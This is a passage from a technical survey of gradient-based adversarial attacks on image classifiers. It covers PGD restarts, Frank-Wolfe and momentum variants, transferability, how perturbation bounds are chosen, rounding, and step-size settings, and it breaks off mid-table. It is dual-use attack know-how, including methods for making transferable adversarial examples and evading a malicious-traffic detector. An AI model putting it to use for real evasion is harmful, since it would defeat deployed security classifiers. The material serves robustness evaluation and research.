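A second toy loss shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a single pixel can change by any amount a between −1 and 1, and the loss is a − 2a³. At the clean image the slope is 1, so BIM raises the pixel and, with small enough steps, settles near a = 0.41, where the loss is 0.27. The highest loss in the range is 1, at a = −1, but moving there from 0 lowers the loss at first. PGD reaches this maximum from any start below −0.41, which is about 30% of the range. With ten independent random starts, the chance that all of them miss the maximum is 3%.

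Testers therefore run PGD several times from different random starts, called restarts. They count an image as correctly classified only if the classifier gets it right after every run. Mądry and colleagues tested an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3 and found these accuracies:

| | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Twenty starts of 40 steps found more errors than one run of 100 steps, but took eight times as many gradient computations. According to Sriramanan and colleagues, random noise helps only when the attacker runs several restarts, since a single random start may be no better than starting from the clean image. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, a 2019 paper on a different attack, states that restarts help most against models trained for robustness.

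Sriramanan and colleagues start each run at a random corner of the box, shifting every pixel by either +ε or −ε, instead of at a point drawn uniformly from the box. They argue that the gradient is more reliable further from the clean image.

### Is PGD the strongest attack that uses gradients?

Nobody can test a network against every possible attack. Mądry and colleagues argue that testers may not need to, because PGD is a "universal" adversary among first-order attacks, which are attacks that use only the gradient of the loss. Their argument has four premises:

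1. An attack within a bound is an attempt to maximise the loss in the box.
2. The box contains many local maxima, but their losses are nearly the same, so it hardly matters which one PGD reaches.
3. Other first-order attacks will not find much higher maxima either. Mądry and colleagues call this a conjecture.
4. First-order methods are the standard tool for optimisation in machine learning, so they cover what an attacker can do in practice. Mądry and colleagues compare this with cryptography, which considers only adversaries with limited computing time.

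If the premises hold, a network that resists PGD also resists all current attacks.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 100,000 random starts per image and continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. They did this on both normally and adversarially trained networks. For each image and network, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers.

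The runs reached different maxima, about as far apart as two random points in the box would be, and the angle between their perturbations was close to 90 degrees. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the clean image, a direction in which FGSM never steps.

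For the third premise, Mądry and colleagues tried other attacks on their adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, for instance, accuracy was 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD and 46.8% under 30 steps with a loss function from Carlini and Wagner. But they also used PGD to optimise that loss, so this comparison tests a different loss, not a different search method.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated maxima with much higher loss could exist. Their random restarts show only that starting points rarely lead to one. If 100,000 starts produce no outlier, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.003% of starting points lead to one. In hundreds of dimensions, a region with that small a share of the volume can still span most of the box. For example, a region that covers half the range of 15 pixels and the full range of all the others takes up only 0.003% of the box.

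Similar losses at the maxima also don't mean that any of them is close to the highest. Suppose the loss of an image with 784 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, is the sum of a − 2a³ over all its pixels, where a is a pixel's perturbation divided by the bound. From a random start, about 30% of the pixels end at −1 and the rest at 0.41, for an average loss of 382. The loss varies little because it is the sum of many independent parts, so almost all of 100,000 restarts would end between 340 and 425. The maxima would also be about as far apart as random points. The highest loss in the box is 784. This example doesn't model a real network, where the pixels interact. It shows only that the losses can cluster tightly even when there is a far higher maximum that random restarts would never find.

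The experiment also measured the loss, whereas robust accuracy depends on the predicted label. When an image is near a decision boundary, a small change in loss can be enough to change whether the classifier gets it wrong. That would explain how 20 restarts could lower the MNIST network's accuracy by 2.5 points at 100 steps even though the maxima have similar losses.

For some networks, a verifier can determine whether PGD missed an adversarial example. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) describe each ReLU with linear inequalities. If a ReLU can be active at some points in the box and inactive at others, they add a binary variable for its state. A solver then searches the entire box and either finds a misclassified point or proves that none exists. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.1, they found adversarial examples for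 4.38% of the test images and proved that the others had none. Across the networks they tested, their method found more adversarial examples than a strong first-order attack.

The gap between the accuracy measured with PGD and the verified lower limit can be small. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) compared PGD with the same kind of verification on networks trained to be provably robust. Correcting three causes of failure in PGD lowered the measured accuracy by 0.58 to 1.61 points, which brought it within 0.46 points of the verified lower limit on one network. However, these networks are unusual because their training already favours models that a verifier can handle, so PGD may do worse on others.

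The fourth premise has a counterexample too. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) presents an attack on ReLU networks that doesn't use gradient descent. Robust accuracy under this attack was similar to or significantly lower than under PGD. Resisting first-order attacks is therefore not enough to make a network robust, though the result doesn't contradict the conjecture about those attacks. Later gradient-based attacks have also beaten plain PGD, mainly by changing the loss.

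### Frank-Wolfe steps, which never leave the box

BIM and PGD may step outside the ε-box and then clip. The Frank-Wolfe method, a standard algorithm for optimisation under constraints, stays inside from the start. Chen and colleagues turned it into an attack. At each step, they find the corner of the ε-box that would be best if the loss were linear, which is the FGSM corner for the current gradient g. They then move a fraction γ of the way towards it:

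δₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)δₜ + γε sign(g).

The new perturbation is a weighted average of two perturbations in the box, so it is also in the box. The attacker still has to clip the image to the valid pixel range, unless the corner comes from the smaller box of perturbations that keep every pixel in that range. A single step from the clean image with γ = 1 is FGSM.

The steps get shorter as a pixel approaches the edge it is moving towards. In the toy loss J with γ = 0.25, b takes the values 0.25, 0.44, 0.58, 0.68 and 0.76 in the first five steps and never reaches 1, whereas BIM reaches 1 in four steps. If a pixel's slope then changes sign, its next step is longer than usual because the opposite edge is far away.

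Chen and colleagues wanted to cause errors with smaller changes. They ran targeted attacks on 1,000 MNIST images and 250 ImageNet images and tuned the settings of each method. The ImageNet results, at ε = 0.05, were as follows:

| Attack | Success rate | Average steps | Average max norm of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.2% | 1 | 0.050 |
| PGD | 100% | 8.7 | 0.049 |
| MI-FGSM (momentum) | 100% | 5.0 | 0.049 |
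| Frank-Wolfe with momentum | 100% | 4.8 | 0.019 |

MI-FGSM is the fair comparison for the Frank-Wolfe attack because both use momentum. The two attacks take almost the same number of steps and differ mainly in the size of the perturbation. A smaller perturbation helps an attacker avoid notice, but it doesn't affect robust accuracy.

With the toy loss, b reaches the edge after four steps without any clipping, because its slope never changes sign and every sign step has the same length. Repeated equal steps in the same direction may therefore explain PGD's larger changes, which Chen and colleagues attribute to projection.

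The method also provides the Frank-Wolfe gap, a linear estimate of how much the loss can still increase within the bound. For the max norm, ignoring the pixel range, the gap is ε‖g‖₁ − g·δ. In the toy loss, it is 2 at (1, 1), where FGSM ends, and 0 at the maximum (0.5, 1). Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest gap in T steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, up to a constant. The proof assumes a smooth loss, which they admit neural networks don't generally have. The gap is also 0 at every local maximum, so a gap of 0 doesn't rule out a higher maximum elsewhere.

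Sriramanan and colleagues compared Frank-Wolfe steps with PGD steps in an attack that adds a second term to the loss. Frank-Wolfe gave a stronger attack than PGD with 10 steps but a weaker one with 100. Frank-Wolfe is therefore more useful for adversarial training, where each attack has to be quick, and PGD for testing.

Under a max-norm bound, avoiding projection saves almost no computation, because projection is only clipping. It saves more under an ℓ1 bound, which limits the sum of the absolute changes and has no simple formula for projection. Under this bound, the best corner puts the whole allowed change on the pixel with the steepest slope. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, tested this on a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.37%. With an ℓ1 bound of 64/255, ten Frank-Wolfe steps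 changed fewer than three values per image on average and lowered accuracy to 92.08%, compared with 94.19% for ten PGD steps. FGSM lowered it to 20.9% with a max-norm bound of 64/255, but that bound allows a far larger total change.

### Momentum

MI-FGSM, which Dong and colleagues introduced, is BIM with momentum. Each step updates the running sum g and then the image:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇L(xₜ, y) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖₁

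xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α sign(gₜ₊₁).

The sum starts at g₀ = 0, and the decay factor μ sets how much of the old sum to keep at each step. With μ = 0 the attack is BIM, and with μ = 1 it gives all past gradients equal weight. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and found that the attack transferred best at around 1. They set α to ε/T for T steps, so the image cannot leave the ε-box and does not need to be clipped to it.

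Dividing by the ℓ1 norm makes the absolute values of each gradient's components add up to 1. Dong and colleagues do this because the size of the gradient varies from step to step, and they note that another norm would also work. BIM doesn't need this, but when gradients are summed, one large gradient could outweigh many small ones. Suppose the first gradient is (2, −1) and every later one is (−0.1, −0.3). After division these become (0.67, −0.33) and (−0.25, −0.75), so with μ = 1 the first pixel reverses direction after three of the later gradients, instead of the 21 it would take without division.

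Momentum can make the attack weaker on the model that supplies the gradient. In the toy loss J, with four steps of 0.25 and μ = 1, the running sum for a is still positive when a reaches its best value of 0.5. The attack therefore keeps increasing a to 1 and ends at (1, 1) with J = 1, the same as FGSM, whereas BIM reaches J = 1.25 in four steps.

The benefit is in how well the adversarial examples transfer to other networks. Dong and colleagues computed adversarial examples on Inception v3 for 1,000 images at ε = 16/255, with ten steps for the iterative attacks, and tested them on other networks. The last column of the table shows results for a version of Inception v3 trained partly on adversarial examples made on other networks.

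| Attack | Inception v3 itself | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| BIM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 15.1% |

BIM always succeeded on the network whose gradients it used but transferred less well than FGSM. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had already found that multi-step attacks transfer somewhat less well than single-step ones. Dong and colleagues explain this as overfitting, in which BIM follows one network's loss surface closely and ends in regions that exist only in that network. As they increased the number of steps from 1 to 10, BIM transferred progressively worse, while MI-FGSM kept most of its transferability. Successive steps of MI-FGSM also pointed in more similar directions, which they believe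 helps it escape such regions. Their other, simpler explanation is that steadier steps produce a perturbation with a larger ℓ2 norm. The toy loss fits this, since momentum ends at an ℓ2 norm of 1.41 and BIM at 1.12.

*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) gives a theoretical version of the overfitting explanation. It proves that, compared with one long step of the same total length, many short steps produce perturbations in which each pixel's effect depends more on the other pixels. Such perturbations tend to transfer less well, which would explain BIM's weakness.

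But multi-step attacks don't always transfer worse. Mądry and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture twice from different random weights and attacked one copy with examples made on the other. With ordinary training, the smaller of their two architectures was 32.9% accurate under transferred FGSM and 6.6% accurate under transferred PGD. This is consistent with the overfitting explanation if two copies of one architecture share most of their peculiarities. Dong and colleagues used networks with different architectures.

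Results from attacking several networks at once support the same conclusion. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks, attacked the average, and tested the resulting images on a held-out network, Inception v3. FGSM succeeded 45.7% of the time, BIM 72.1% and MI-FGSM 87.9%. BIM now transferred better than FGSM, as one would expect if the average has fewer peculiarities to overfit. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that a momentum attack on such an average won both attack tracks of a contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference.

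Adversarially trained networks were harder to fool by transfer. Even when Dong and colleagues used six networks, two of them adversarially trained, MI-FGSM fooled the adversarially trained network they had left out on only 23.3% to 40.3% of images, compared with 9.9% to 18.7% for BIM.

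## What the perturbation bound means and how its size is chosen

Every attack described so far starts from a given bound ε, and the size of that bound can decide the result. In *SDM* (2026), one attack's success rate on a defended CIFAR-100 network rises from 59.6% at ε = 4/255 to 99.5% at ε = 24/255. Readers can therefore learn little from a robust accuracy unless they know the bound, its units and why the tester chose it.

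### Units and normalisation

A bound of 8/255, or 0.031, lets each colour value change by up to eight brightness levels. Some papers write the same bound as ε = 8. Mądry and colleagues used both conventions, with ε = 0.3 for MNIST and ε = 8 for CIFAR-10. The MNIST bound is much larger, since 0.3 is about 76 levels.

Many networks take inputs that the engineer has normalised by subtracting the mean m and dividing by the standard deviation s. Subtracting m doesn't affect the size of a change, but dividing by s turns a bound of ε into ε/s. If s is 0.25, a bound of 8/255 becomes 0.125. An attacker who forgets this and applies 8/255 to the normalised values allows a change of only 2/255 in the original image, and the network looks more robust than it is. Each colour channel usually has its own s, so a single bound on the image becomes three different bounds after normalisation. The simplest way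 to avoid mistakes is to treat normalisation as the first layer of the network and attack the image on its original scale.

In the best-known FGSM demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007 on GoogLeNet and described it as the smallest step of an 8-bit image. That step is 0.0039 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it is larger here because GoogLeNet rescales pixels to a wider range.

### Converting to the ℓ2 norm

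The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation within the bound is at most √(dε²) = ε√d, which is reached when all d coordinates of the image change by the full ε. FGSM reaches this maximum if no component of the gradient is zero and no pixel is clipped to its valid range.

| Image | Coordinates (d) | ε | Largest ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit, 28 × 28 | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
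| Photograph, 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 8/255 | 12.2 |

An ℓ2 bound of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image allows every change that a max-norm bound of 8/255 allows, as well as others, such as changing one colour value from 0 to 1. A classifier that resists every change within the ℓ2 bound therefore also resists every change within the max-norm bound. Resistance within the max-norm bound guarantees resistance only up to an ℓ2 norm of 0.031, because a larger change could fall entirely on one colour value and exceed 8/255.

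### Where the usual values came from

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the first justification, an argument from precision, but it supports a bound of only about 1/255 for photographs. They justified their bound of 0.25 for MNIST differently. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a classifier should tolerate values that vary over a range of width 0.5, or 0.25 in either direction.

After their first comparison of attacks on ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues used no bound above 16/255. They explained that people see changes within this bound as slight noise, if at all, and that the attacks already cause many errors. Only the first reason concerns whether the label stays correct, since the second is about making the experiment useful.

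Mądry and colleagues trained and tested networks with perturbation bounds of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They wrote that the allowed changes should capture perceptual similarity, and they adopted the max norm because earlier work had studied it as a natural choice. These reasons don't explain why they chose 0.3 and 8/255. Later researchers kept these values mainly because a shared bound makes results comparable. The standard bound for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, is still 8/255.

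Recent studies mostly use several bounds around these values. *RobustBlack* (2024) uses 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) attacks detectors of AI-generated images at 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. *SDM* covers the range from 4/255 to 24/255, and the 2026 test of CLIP described earlier uses 4/255.

### Does a small max norm leave the meaning unchanged?

The usual defence of the bound is an argument in three steps:

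1. If no colour value changes by more than ε, a person sees much the same picture.
2. If a person sees much the same picture, the correct label is the same.
3. The original label is therefore correct everywhere in the ε-box, and a classifier that gives a different label anywhere in the box is wrong.

For changes below the precision of the file format, the first step holds. For larger bounds, it is a claim about human vision that experiments can test. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural study in which no pixel p-norm matched human perception. Three alternatives also failed, including structural similarity (a standard measure of image quality) and distance measured inside a neural network. Of the 32 papers in its survey of attack research, 27 used a pixel norm.

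A norm can be large for a harmless change and small for a change that matters. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) gives a one-pixel shift as an example of a harmless change with a large norm. Suppose an image shows a white vertical stroke, 20 pixels tall and 3 wide, on a black background. Moving the stroke one pixel to the right wouldn't change how anyone reads the digit, but it turns 20 white pixels black along the left edge and 20 black pixels white along the right edge. The max norm of this change is 1, more than three times the MNIST bound, and the ℓ2 norm is √40, or about 6.3.

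The conclusion of the three-step argument is only that small changes are harmless, so the shift, a harmless change outside the ε-box, doesn't refute it. But a good result shows robustness only to changes inside the box, and a classifier that resists all of them can still fail when someone moves the image slightly.

### Changes within the bound that alter the label

A change inside the box that alters the correct label does refute the argument, because the first two steps rule out such a change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such changes on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, they searched for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to build a perturbation as large as the bound allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by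 hand in an image editor that enforced a bound. Forty people then labelled the digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people chose the same new label.

| Bound | Automatic changes that succeeded | Hand-made changes that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

All the raters agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, so careless labelling can't explain these figures. The percentages are lower limits, because a better search might have found label-changing perturbations for more digits. So at 0.3, the standard MNIST bound, the box around at least a fifth of the digits contains an image for which the original label is wrong.

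This can make a bad classifier look good. Another team had trained a network and proved that it classifies at least 87% of MNIST test digits correctly under any change up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples at that bound, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human raters only 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label is right for every image within the bound.

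Adversarial training seems to encourage the same fault. Among the digits whose label had changed at 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label for 33%, and a network trained with PGD at 0.3 gave it for none. The samples were small, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at bounds from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people fell as the training bound rose. They explain that ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because MNIST contains only centred, straightened digits, so the test set lacks the ambiguous shapes between two classes.

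Choosing a better ε can't fully solve this. Suppose the nearest image with a different correct label is at a distance of 0.35 from some digit, and a harmless one-pixel shift is at a distance of 1. Any bound large enough to include the shift also includes the image with the different label. The norm is also hard to replace. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure which always places images of the same class closer than images of other classes would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because anyone who had one could classify a new image by finding the nearest labelled one.

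There is less evidence for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which a change of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. They also cite work that reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10 at 25/255. Whether a large perturbation can make the original label wrong also depends on the task. The detectors that Eddoubi and colleagues attacked at 32/255 decide whether a computer generated an image. No perturbation turns a generated image into a real photograph, so the label stays correct even if a large bound spoils the picture.

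### Human accuracy at 8/255

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested people on images perturbed within the standard CIFAR-10 bound. They first trained a network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes versions of PGD. This accuracy was 3 points above the previous record. Under attack, the network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people and the AI model GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of those images, and the people then labelled the clean versions.

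The raters' average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network, often because the attack had produced a recognisable object of that class. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

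If people would have labelled the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises this to 96.46% and raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from many training runs and predicted that networks' accuracy would also level off near 90%, regardless of computing power and data.

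The two estimates of 90% agree, which is suggestive, but the human estimate is rough because it comes from three people, all on the research team. CIFAR-10 images are also tiny, so an object is easier to obscure than in a larger photograph. The count of 727 also depends on the network attacked as well as on the bound. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier findings that images made against robust networks fool people more easily than images made against ordinary ones. A plausible reason is that faint noise is enough to fool an ordinary network, while a robust one fails only when the attack changes something that people also use to recognize the object. A bound that causes no problems when testing an ordinary network can therefore be too large for testing a robust one.

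### The bound as a test condition

One reply to these objections is that the bound sets a condition for a test, as a crash test fixes one speed, and was never meant to model perception. Mądry and colleagues took this modest view when they left fuller notions of perceptual similarity to future research. On this view, a classifier that fails inside a small box has failed an easy test, and the failure counts even though the box leaves out shifts and rotations.

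The reply deals with the one-pixel shift but not with perturbations that change the correct label, because a test that marks correct answers as errors is faulty. The reply works only if ε is small enough for the original labels to remain correct. As another remedy, Bartoldson and colleagues propose having people identify the invalid images and remove them from the benchmark.

A perturbation bound used as a test condition also needs a purpose. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* accepts that small-norm changes may be worth studying for reasons unrelated to security. But it objects to papers that present them as a security problem without asking whether a real attacker would need to keep the changes small, or would prefer a method that involves no machine learning. Some attacks add a perceptual penalty to the loss to model perception more closely than a norm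 bound does.

### Varying ε to check the attack

Testing at many bounds also checks whether the attack works. True robust accuracy can't rise with ε, so a measured rise larger than sampling noise means the attack missed errors, as it probably did in the test of Llama 3.2 Vision.

When ε is large enough, we can put a limit on robust accuracy without running an attack. With pixels between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.5, the attacker can move every pixel to 0.5 and so turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image a single label, which is right for only 10% of a test set with ten equally common classes, so true robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. With ε = 1, the attacker can turn any image into any other, so accuracy must be 0 for any classifier that ever gives more than one label. Mądry and colleagues used the grey image to show that FGSM alone is an unreliable test, because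 an earlier paper that relied on it had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend extending the curve until accuracy reaches 0. If it never does, the tester is applying the attack incorrectly. Running the attack at every bound takes a lot of computation, so they suggest a binary search for each image, which starts at a middle value of ε and moves to a smaller one if the attack succeeds or a larger one if it fails. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports its results for 15 attacks and 16 defences mainly as such curves.

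*SDM* includes a curve that fails this check. On CIFAR-100, with ℓ2 bounds from 0.5 to 3.0, the success rate of an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's method was 88.9% at the fourth of six bounds and 89.0% at the last two. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, reached 99.96% at the largest bound, so the first attack missed about a tenth of the errors APGD found. At the smallest max-norm bound, however, the same method beat APGD by 61.6% to 59.6%, so a test at one bound can mislead about which attack is stronger.

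An attack that reduces accuracy to 0 at a large bound may still be weak at smaller ones. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) presents a defence whose accuracy falls to 0 under seven-step PGD at large bounds, and takes this as a sign that there is no gradient masking, where misleading or vanishing gradients make attacks fail although adversarial examples exist. But an attack could miss half the errors at 8/255 and still find an error for every image at 128/255, where nearly any large change will do. The check can detect badly broken attacks, but it can't show that an attack is strong at the bound that matters.

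The check is also informative only if ε alone changes. In *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran FGSM, BIM and PGD on vision-language models at five levels of severity, defined by parameters such as the number of steps and the step size. Accuracy can fall from one level to the next because the attack searches longer, rather than because it is allowed to change the image more. By contrast, *RobustBlack* first quadruples the effort of two attacks at a fixed bound of 4/255, then raises ε in separate tests.

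Xu and colleagues also report that the accuracy of the model LLaVA-1.5 on one set of questions rose from 58% on clean images to 64% under both FGSM and BIM. A perfect search can't raise accuracy, because the unchanged image is always within the bound, so this result should prompt a check of the attack.

### Rounding to whole brightness levels

Attack software usually works with fractional pixel values, but common image formats store only whole levels. BIM produces whole levels if it starts from a stored image and both α and ε are whole numbers of levels. PGD's random start produces fractional levels, and so does a step size such as 0.01, which is 2.55 levels.

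Rounding to the nearest level moves each pixel by at most half a level. If the attack has raised a pixel from 100 to 100.4, rounding restores the original value. Rounding can also push a pixel past the bound. With ε = 0.03, or 7.65 levels, a pixel changed by the full ε ends up 8 levels from its original value after rounding. This can't happen if ε is a whole number of levels.

*DMS* (2024) measured the effect of rounding on 1,000 ImageNet images with the network Inception v3. After rounding, the success rate was 86.2% for BIM, 96.1% for PGD and only 24.6% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that works, so its images tend to lie just past the decision boundary, where a slight disturbance can undo the error. Its success rate was 82.0% when the fraction was dropped instead of rounded, probably because dropping the fraction cancels small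 increases but enlarges small decreases. For example, a pixel lowered from 100 to 99.8 becomes 99.

*DMS* remedies this by rounding each pixel up if its slope is positive and down if it is negative, which amounts to one more sign step of less than one level. This raised the success rate to 96.3% for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 100% for BIM. The study set the bound for BIM and PGD at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 levels, so its figures don't show how much rounding matters at 8/255. A tester can find out by saving the attacked images in a lossless format such as PNG, as Eddoubi and colleagues did, and classifying the saved files.

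### Tables of data with unlike features

A single ε makes sense for an image because all its coordinates are brightness values. It suits a table of loan applications less well if the columns include age in years and income in pounds. A bound of 1 would allow age to change by one year but income by only one pound, and a bound of 500 would allow age to change by 500 years.

When features have different units, the natural solution is to give each feature its own bound εᵢ. The derivation of FGSM still works because it treats each coordinate separately. The best single step on a linear loss is δᵢ = εᵢ sign(gᵢ), which raises the loss by ε₁|g₁| + ε₂|g₂| + … + εₙ|gₙ|, and projection clips each feature to its own range. Suppose the loss rises by 0.05 per year of age and by 0.0001 per pound of income. With bounds of one year and £500, each feature adds 0.05 to the loss. Dividing every feature by its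 εᵢ and using a bound of 1 gives the same attack.

Dividing each feature by its standard deviation and using one ε for all of them is simpler, but it assumes that a feature's typical spread measures how much it can change without changing the correct answer. If incomes have a standard deviation of £20,000, a bound of 0.5 allows a change of £10,000, which could turn a bad loan into a good one. A safer starting point, based on the precision argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, is to set εᵢ to the feature's measurement or recording error. A feature that the attacker can't alter gets a bound of 0. Counts and categories need their own constraints, because a small fractional change to them has no meaning, and rounding a count of 3.1 accounts back to 3 removes it.

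## Choosing the step size and the number of steps

Besides the bound ε, BIM and PGD need a step size α and a number of steps T. If the steps are too short, pixels never reach the edge of the ε-box. If they are too long, a pixel whose best value lies inside the box keeps overshooting that value. In both cases the attack misses errors, and the model looks more robust than it is.

### How far the steps can reach

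A sign step moves a pixel by α, or not at all if its slope is zero. After T steps, a pixel is therefore at most Tα from where it started. From its clean value, at the centre of its range, a pixel can reach an edge only if

Tα ≥ ε.

If it starts at one edge and its best value is at the other, it has to cross the whole range, which requires

Tα ≥ 2ε.

BIM starts every pixel at the centre of its allowed range, a distance ε from either edge, so T steps of size α can reach an edge if Tα ≥ ε. PGD starts at a random point, which can be up to 2ε from the edge where the pixel should end, so it needs Tα ≥ 2ε to ensure that every pixel can reach that edge. With a uniform random start, this distance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ε, so if Tα equals ε, only half of the pixels can reach the edge.

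Both conditions are minimum requirements, because they assume that no pixel moves the wrong way. Each wrong step wastes two steps, itself and the one that undoes it. With ten steps of ε/10 from the centre, a pixel that takes two wrong steps ends at 0.6ε instead of ε.

In the first BIM experiments, Kurakin and colleagues left a little room for steps in the wrong direction. They changed each pixel by one level per step and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps at ε = 8, 20 at ε = 16 and 36 at ε = 32. A pixel can therefore take one wrong step at ε = 8, or two when ε is 16 or more, and still reach the edge of the allowed range. They called the rule a heuristic and chose it partly to limit computation. It wouldn't suit PGD, because the steps never add up to 2ε.

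*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) shows the effect of steps that are too short. Rajhans and Khawarev tested a small neural network that detects malicious network traffic, with every feature scaled to a standard deviation of 1. In earlier work they had found PGD weaker than FGSM, which is odd, since PGD searches the same box and computes ten gradients instead of one. To find out why, they ran ten-step PGD with five step sizes at nine bounds, evenly spaced from 0.033 to 0.30. Their robustness index is the average accuracy over bounds from 0 to 0.30, so a lower index means a stronger attack. The table's second and third columns follow from the reach condition for an attack that starts at the clean input.

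| Attack | Furthest a feature can move | Bounds at which it can reach the edge | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, α = 0.005 | 0.05 | 1 of 9 | 0.776 |
| PGD, α = 0.01 | 0.10 | 3 of 9 | 0.761 |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 0.20 | 6 of 9 | 0.724 |
| FGSM | ε | 9 of 9 | 0.713 |
| PGD, α = 0.05 | 0.50 | 9 of 9 | 0.679 |
| PGD, α = 0.10 | 1.00 | 9 of 9 | 0.674 |

PGD beats FGSM at exactly the step sizes that can reach the edge at every bound. Each index comes from a single run, but the trend is consistent.

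Rajhans and Khawarev instead explain the result by arguing that at small bounds the ten steps overshoot and clipping keeps the features away from the edge, whereas at ε = 0.30 ten steps of 0.01 add up to exactly the bound. But clipping leaves an overshooting feature on the edge, and ten steps of 0.01 add up to only 0.10, so the attack falls short of the edge only at bounds above 0.10.

The effect would appear on any data if the tester kept α fixed while raising ε far enough, although they describe it as specific to data scaled in this way. Scaling matters only because 0.01, an ordinary step for pixels between 0 and 1, is very short when ε is 0.30. Their remedy is to recalculate α as ε/T for each bound. This satisfies the first condition, but a pixel can then reach the bound only if every step moves it in the same direction.

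### Why a fixed step cannot settle at a peak

In the toy loss for BIM, steps of 0.2 leave the first pixel alternating between 0.4 and 0.6. That pixel contributes a − a² to the loss, where a is its value, so its contribution stays at 0.24, below the maximum of 0.25 at a = 0.5. A step of 0.1 from either value reaches 0.5.

More generally, a fixed sign step that doesn't land exactly on the peak ends up alternating between two values α apart, one on each side of the peak. The nearer value is at most α/2 from the peak, but the other can be almost α away. Near a smooth peak, the amount by which the loss falls short of its maximum grows with the square of the distance, so halving α cuts the worst-case shortfall to a quarter.

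An attacker can keep the best image seen during the run instead of the last one, but this helps less with several pixels, because they may be closest to their best values at different steps. Suppose the loss for two pixels a and b is −(a − 0.45)² − (b − 0.55)², which is highest at a = 0.45 and b = 0.55. With steps of 0.2 from zero, the pixels move together and end up alternating between (0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.6). The loss is −0.025 at both points. The attack never reaches (0.4, 0.6), where the loss would be higher, at −0.005.

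Eddoubi and colleagues varied the step size in attacks on detectors of AI-generated images, and their results show the cost of both long and short steps. They used 1,000 images, 200 of them real and 200 from each of four image generators. They computed each attack on six detectors and tested the result on a seventh, and repeated this until every detector had been the seventh. Their measure of success starts from the AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random generated image a higher score than a random real one. Success is the percentage by which the attack lowers the AUROC, averaged over the seven detectors and three random starts. With ten steps, the results were as follows:

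| ε | α | α as a share of ε | Reach of 10 steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
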